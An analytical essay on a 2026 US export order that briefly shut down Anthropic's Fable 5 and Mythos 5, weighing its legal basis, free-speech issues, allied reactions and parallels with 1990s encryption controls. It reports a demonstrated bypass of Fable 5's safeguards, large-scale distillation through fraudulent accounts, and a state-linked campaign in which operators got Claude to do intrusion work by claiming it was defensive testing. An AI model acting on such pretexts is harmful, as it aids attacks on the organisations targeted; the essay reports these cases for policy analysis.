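A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can cut off users at any time, and a government can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

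### Eighteen days in June

The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice to a single company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

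The government's side came mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out his account. According to Sacks, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way round Fable 5's safeguards. He said this weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and they issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

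Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow weakness that had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers reported the weakness and that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

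Anthropic ran those tests and had an interest in the result. But if the results are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from China, because Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model. Officials may have feared that the same weakness would expose more dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a general way to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic mentions no request to fix or withdraw the model in either of its accounts, so it is hard to tell whether the order was a last resort.

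Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a California judge called the label unlawful retaliation in August. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure in June. The government also asked OpenAI, though it did not order it, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

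On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's central provision, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, probably because officials could check a short list of users. On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

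By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless programming requests, which it passed to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warning of serious weaknesses and computing power for official tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

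The order did little to keep technology from anyone, but it gave the government a strong bargaining position because Anthropic was losing business every day and officials could restore access as quickly as they had removed it. They would not have had this leverage over a company that had already published its model's weights.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order barred anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests arrived. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but a filter based on location would have admitted a French engineer in Chicago and blocked an American in Paris.

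Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools, customer services and software agents that send requests automatically. If a bank in New York uses such a tool, Anthropic sees the bank's account, not the Indian programmer whose work prompted the request. To comply, Anthropic would have needed the bank to check its staff and keep some of them from using the tool. Customers who reached the models through the large cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

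A chip exporter can usually look up its buyer before shipping, but a hosted model serves huge numbers of people who may never have proved their nationality. With enough notice, Anthropic could have asked for that proof, though doing so would have driven away customers and required it to collect a lot of sensitive data. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

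### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

The order was lawful only if the EAR controlled the models and giving foreigners access to them counted as an export.

The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not identify any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter also appears to be the first time the department treated a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the definition best. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

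Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have been exempt under section 734.7, which excludes published software. That looks difficult to argue, because the exclusion requires the software itself to be available without restrictions on further distribution. Hundreds of millions of people could use Anthropic's commercial model, but none of them could download it or pass it on.

The harder question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The letter relied partly on the deemed export rule, which covers releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology. Glancing at a machine is not necessarily enough, and neither is a theoretical chance of access. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but doesn't see the weights, design or source code.

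BIS had taken the same view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, which were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, but the bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has, but together with the three opinions it made the department's position harder to defend.

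The government's best reply is that a rival might eventually obtain much of what the weights contain through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares a hosted model to object code, the machine-language form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer object code into something like the source code, but the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an ordinary prompt one.

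The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export. But users in other countries receive only the model's answers, and the government would have to show that something controlled had left the country. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it might justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers. It is a poor reason to block ordinary uses, such as a Canadian lawyer asking about a contract.

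Rozenshtein also raises the theory that some answers are themselves technology. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user plainly receives them. But the letter named the models and did not mention any kind of answer, and most of the answers it would block did not exist yet. To defend a ban on all of them, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, which was the point the two sides disputed.

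### The powers the letter cited

Section 744.22 of the EAR, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some grounds for that worry. But the order covered every foreign national worldwide, including citizens of close allies, and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has usually used is-informed letters to tell chip and equipment companies that they need a licence to deal with specified parties in China.

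The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits an AI model more naturally, but it authorizes controls on exports without settling whether foreign access to a hosted model is an export. In a letter on 18 June, members of the House asked the department to list every legal authority it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

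Other legal routes had problems too. Entry 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, was not being used, and it would not have covered people who only send prompts. American sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has its own exception for informational materials. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary entry on its control list, with technical thresholds for every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models might need a licence, though the dispute over remote access would remain.

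Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set out the process in a statute, with clear standards and technical evidence. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to act if the government intends to switch models on and off. BIS's rule on rented computing power avoids the legal difficulty of treating a customer's remote use as an export, because it controls shipments of chips instead.

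### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The first known challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada. It had built its legal software around Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The company also argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

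Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, a reference to the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict such materials. The amendment does not apply to the Export Control Reform Act, which the letter had cited, so the argument would matter most if the government used emergency powers instead.

The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, leaving nothing for a judge to cancel. Courts normally dismiss a case at that point, though they sometimes continue if the government could easily do the same thing again. No ruling has been prominently reported since. If the suit ends without one, the legality of the June order will stay as uncertain as that of the encryption rules, which the government relaxed before the appeals courts had finished with Karn's and Bernstein's cases.

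### Are weights speech?

A control that export law allows may still violate the First Amendment. Junger's case established in one federal circuit that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In Bernstein's case, a court objected to making authors ask permission before publishing source code, though its opinion was later withdrawn. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the software developer Mozilla applied this reasoning to model weights, warning the Commerce Department that controls on publishing them might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In separate comments, CDT (2024) argued that the government might have to tailor any rules for open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

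Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that a programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but even an expert would learn nothing from reading a file of weights, which is a list of billions of numbers. People share the file so that computers can run it. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech.

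One objection is that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to operate a model and seldom to describe anything. That is true of most downloads, but some researchers study weights with special software to learn how models work. The Second Circuit was also willing in *Corley* to treat even object code as speech between programmers who could understand it.

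Under the Third Circuit's test for gun files, which depends on how people use the code and who is communicating with whom, the answer would probably vary from case to case. A scientist who publishes weights beside a paper so that colleagues can examine them has a better claim than a company that posts the same file for customers to run. The test would also require the publisher to supply the evidence.

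Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, someone might release weights to protest AI regulation, so that the release itself carries a message. The government could still win by showing that its rule served an important purpose unrelated to that message and restricted no more speech than necessary. Second, users may have rights of their own. By analogy, the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. He thinks a limit on weights would rarely infringe users' rights, since most people use hosted models.

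The June order weakens that reassurance because it shut down the hosted models. Many companies also depend on weights they can run elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half the responding companies ran most of their working AI on open-weight models. A trade group that lobbies for such models reported the figure, so it may not represent business in general.

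### Are a model's answers speech?

The case for First Amendment protection is stronger for a model's answers than for its weights, because people read the answers. It is less obvious whose speech the answers are. A model has no constitutional rights, so a court would have to rely on the rights of the developer, who shaped how the model replies, or of the user, who wants to receive information. An American user would have a stronger case than a foreigner abroad, who generally cannot invoke the First Amendment.

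The legal analysis also depends on what the model's answer contains. In *Corley*, the court let the government restrict DVD-unlocking code because of what the code did, and a working attack program is close to that. A summary of a court ruling is ordinary text, but the June order blocked it too. If a judge applied intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it needed to block the summary to stop the attack. A challenger could cite the filter that Anthropic finished within weeks as proof that a narrower remedy existed. Officials could reply that the filter did not exist on 12 June and that they could not safely wait for it.

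The government's procedure might be easier to challenge. The letter gave no reasons, and if it required permission for speech, a court could insist on the safeguards that *Freedman* required of film censors, including a quick decision and prompt judicial review. But the court would first have to decide whether the order restricted speech or only the use of a powerful tool.

### How allies reacted

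Under the order, a British hospital faced much the same restrictions as a Chinese spy agency. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. In Britain, a commentator in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* called the shutdown the country's biggest wake-up call yet and urged the government to pay for domestic alternatives. Allied defenders also waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. American organisations regained access first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when its international partners could regain it.

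Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such episodes push other countries towards open-weight models, since no government can switch off a model that someone else has already downloaded. They recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and keep an open-weight model ready on machines in their own country. They estimate that running models for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Training one leading model may cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and a country that wanted to keep up would then have to pay to train the next one.

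Even Britain, which is spending heavily on AI, is far from that scale. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. This supports their view that allies will pay a great deal to avoid depending on American permission, although Europe also wanted its own satellite industry. But a stored model soon falls behind the ones attackers may be using, whereas a navigation system stays useful for decades.

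Foreign governments can also restrict access to open-weight models. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese models led 179 founders and companies to sign a letter of protest, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement in favour of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that same week. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a website or a hosting company. Those countries would still need chips to run the models, and the best chips are subject to American export controls.

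The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and may never happen again, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. They admit that they are generalising from one episode, and complaints in the weeks after a shutdown are poor evidence of what governments will eventually buy. Customers do sometimes design American control out of a product, as they did with the ITAR-free satellite. For AI, a country can start to do this just by downloading a file, which is much cheaper than building a satellite and lets it keep using American models while they are available.

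## Whether the encryption precedent applies to advanced AI

Some critics of the June order thought the government was repeating an old mistake. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus), Michael Aaron Cody compares the order with the investigation of Philip Zimmermann over PGP and with the Clipper chip. He argues that a government can restrict heavy goods that few companies make, but a trained model is a file that crosses borders in seconds. He concludes that "You cannot embargo math that's already out." LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) similarly advises companies to assume that attackers already have equivalent tools.

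But Fable 5 was not "already out" in the way PGP was, because its weights stayed on Anthropic's machines and foreigners could not download them as they had PGP. They could still get a different model with some of the same abilities. Cody points out that the order did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded more often. How futile the order was therefore depends on how good the substitutes were, and they were probably worse for the most demanding attacks.

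Cody also writes that the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996 because it could not stop published mathematics from spreading. Yet strict limits on commercial products lasted until 2000, and online commerce did more than published mathematics to end them.

### Lewis's and Leung's histories

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that controls of this kind also harm the country that imposes them. He describes six cases, including satellites, encryption and computers, in which American companies lost business and foreign rivals grew. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, for example, Turkey developed its own, such as the Bayraktar, and became a competitor. Lewis expects the chip controls to leave China with stronger chip and AI industries.

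Lewis chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, and some of the losses had other causes, such as the slump in demand for satellites after 2000. His encryption case suggests the damage can be temporary, since he reports that American software companies outcompeted foreign rivals once the restrictions ended. He also concedes that controls on the know-how for military jet engine parts have worked. The most advanced AI chips are more like those parts than like encryption software, because very few companies can make them.

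*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, more systematically compares American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three fields, as the technology matured, the government tried harder to stop companies from spreading it abroad. The government had the most power in aerospace, where companies depend on government contracts, and Congress imposed satellite controls that the industry opposed. Cryptography companies earned little of their revenue from the government and eventually won looser rules.

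Leung predicted that the United States would use export controls on AI, that they would have limited effect on software, and that companies and researchers would resist them. The government has since used such controls, but their effect on software is hard to judge because BIS never enforced its rule on model weights and the June order lasted only 18 days. Like cryptography companies, AI companies sell mainly to private customers. On Leung's account this should weaken the government's position, but Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. Leung cautions that three American cases cannot predict exceptional events and that AI may be an exception.

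### Controls on physical inputs

Many people who think software controls are futile accept that hardware is easier to control. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that export controls work best on physical technology that officials can identify and isolate, such as quantum computers, which need bulky refrigeration and shielding. Training a leading AI model also takes scarce equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced systems, and that the cost of training such a system grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

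The table compares the encryption software of the 1990s with three things that an AI control can cover.

| | Encryption software | AI chips | Open weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Almost nothing | Copying one takes an advanced factory | Almost nothing | Users receive only answers; imitating the model takes a training run |
| Suppliers | Hundreds of products from dozens of countries | One main designer and one main manufacturer | A small group of leading developers, mostly Chinese | A few leading companies, mostly American |
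| What else a user needs | A home computer | Servers, a data centre and electricity | A home computer for small models, dozens of chips for the largest | An account |
| Legal protection for publishers | Printed code exempt; one appeals court treats source code as speech | None for selling chips | Published files mostly exempt; free-speech protection untested | Unsettled whether foreign use is an export, according to Harvard Law Review |
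| People needed to break the control | One | One for a few chips, a network for thousands | None after publication | One to lend an account or copy the weights, an organisation to distil at scale |

Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, so Cody overstates the difference between chips and files when he says that nobody can secretly move chips across borders in bulk. But each of those chips had to be made in a factory, unlike copies of a file.

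Controls on physical goods also encourage companies to develop substitutes. Stout cites Ernest Liu and colleagues' study of the "China Rule", which the United States introduced in 2007. Chinese imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Patents don't show how good the resulting products were, so this is better evidence that the companies tried to develop substitutes than that they succeeded.

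Chip controls are also better at preserving a lead in AI than at keeping a given level of ability from other countries. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Cheaper hardware, better software and competition all contributed. A country that can't afford enough chips to run a powerful model today may therefore be able to run it fairly soon, just as ordinary computers came to exceed the limits set for supercomputers.

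For hosted models, Stout would rely on the companies themselves, which can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions. He cites Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to collect answers and train on them.

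The government threatened to respond with sanctions and the Entity List. Stout notes that listing Moonshot would restrict what American companies could supply to it, but would not stop an American from downloading its model. A ban on the model file under emergency powers would be open to challenge under the exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

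### Whether a leaky control is worth having

Lind and Mastanduno, who studied the Cold War embargo, think a leaky control can be worthwhile if the country imposing it uses the time gained. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that past controls on weapons technology slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them.

With encryption, the delay mostly hurt defenders, such as the banks and ordinary users who went without good protection. A delay in the spread of AI hacking tools could help defenders instead, if they get the tools first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used its Mythos models to find flaws in important software, and Cody reports that the project had found more than 10,000 serious ones before the June shutdown. But Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

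The June order delayed defenders too. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter against the order, organised by a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told the magazine that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". That is true of attackers who have their own copy of a comparable model, but a host can close the accounts of those who depend on a hosted one, so it can sometimes delay attackers while serving defenders. In Commey's model, early access for selected defenders did better than permanent restriction.

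A government also has to keep the control in place long enough for defenders to benefit. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Mastanduno notes that China can retaliate by withholding rare earths and other critical materials, which the Soviet Union could not do. He says the Trump administration pressed allies to tighten their controls, then offered to loosen American controls on China in exchange for minerals and soybean purchases. Allies have less reason to bear the cost of a restriction if Washington may trade it away.

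### Where restricted activity goes

Gomes argues that restricting AI models without offering a monitored alternative pushes people towards unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, so officials see less of what is happening. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is weak evidence about export controls, because an employee needs only a web browser to use a prohibited tool, while a company training a model needs thousands of chips.

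Something similar did happen with encryption, when European banks bought from the German company Brokat instead of accepting weak American products. But a restriction can move some activity elsewhere and still reduce the total harm. Suppose it stops a share s of harmful activity, and the rest becomes k times as dangerous because nobody is watching it:

harm compared with before = (1 − s) × k

If half the activity stops, harm falls by a quarter if the rest becomes 1.5 times as dangerous, but rises by half if the rest becomes three times as dangerous. Nobody has measured how much activity stops or how much more dangerous the rest becomes for AI models. Determined criminals are also the least likely to stop, so a large fall in overall use may reduce harm only slightly.

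Gomes would let weights circulate and put the safeguards in hardware, for example in chips that can prove what they are running. Like the Clipper chip, this proposal depends on persuading customers to buy hardware with a function that governments want. Clipper failed partly because buyers had other choices. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer, so the requirement might work for longer, though it would give Huawei a selling point. It also would not cover chips that people already own, as Gomes acknowledges.

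He wants an international body to run the system, with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. This idea has some historical support. Gallagher and colleagues find that cooperative controls on nuclear technology were weaker than some governments wanted, but more stable and successful than attempts to deny access to conventional military technology.

### Protecting oneself and attacking others

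Encrypting an email makes it harder for others to read but gives the sender no power over anyone else's computer. Encryption can still cause harm by hiding a crime, and ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files. But most of its uses are protective, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because both people in a conversation need it.

A model that finds software flaws can help a defender or an attacker. Cody says there is no real difference between offensive and defensive uses, so a law cannot separate them. He is largely right about the search for flaws, which looks much the same in both cases, but the uses differ once a flaw is found. The defender has to write a fix and install it on every affected machine, while the attacker needs only one machine without the fix. PGP protected people as soon as they and their correspondents installed it, but a published hacking model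 may be useful to attackers before defenders have finished their repairs.

Officials in the 1990s worried that PGP would hide messages from them, but advanced AI can be used to break into computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the results because the model invented some of them.

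A closer precedent is the control on intrusion software that the Wassenaar countries agreed to in 2013. Cody recounts that the control's vague definitions covered legitimate security testing, and that the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and companies objected. The department adopted a narrower version in 2021, with exceptions for much defensive work. This history suggests a control on hacking tools is hard to write but not necessarily impossible.

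The difference between protection and attack is a better argument for controlling particular abilities than for controlling whole models, since most people use AI for tasks such as writing and ordinary programming. It also weakens the case for leaking a dangerous model as civil disobedience. Rawls thought acts likely to injure people were incompatible with civil disobedience. PGP exposed other people to some risk, but a powerful hacking model could directly harm hospitals and businesses that had no say in its release.

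### One programmer, one company and one insider

Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP himself, and officials had no obvious way of knowing about it before he released it. Training a leading AI model takes an organisation with many employees, large data centres and a lot of money. Officials can find such an organisation and threaten it with penalties, and it has a business to lose if it disobeys.

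After training, however, one person with access may be able to copy the weights. If N people have access, and each independently has a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent with 20 people and 63 per cent with 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the risks may not be independent, because a single unpopular decision could anger many employees. A company can reduce the danger by giving fewer people access and limiting how fast data leaves its servers. At 10 megabits per second, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 13 days to copy.

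Export controls are poorly suited to preventing leaks of model weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on a hosted model's weights would mainly affect foreign employees. But nationality is a poor guide to who might leak a file, since an American employee could post it just as easily.

An insider who leaked an employer's model would also have a weaker legal position than Zimmermann or Bernstein, who were sharing their own work. The employer could sue for theft of trade secrets, even if a court accepted that weights were speech.

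PGP kept improving after its release because volunteers in several countries could rewrite it. By contrast, people with a leaked AI model could adapt it, but few could afford to train its successor. If comparable open-weight models keep appearing within four to seven months, a leak would make the model's abilities widely available only about that much sooner.
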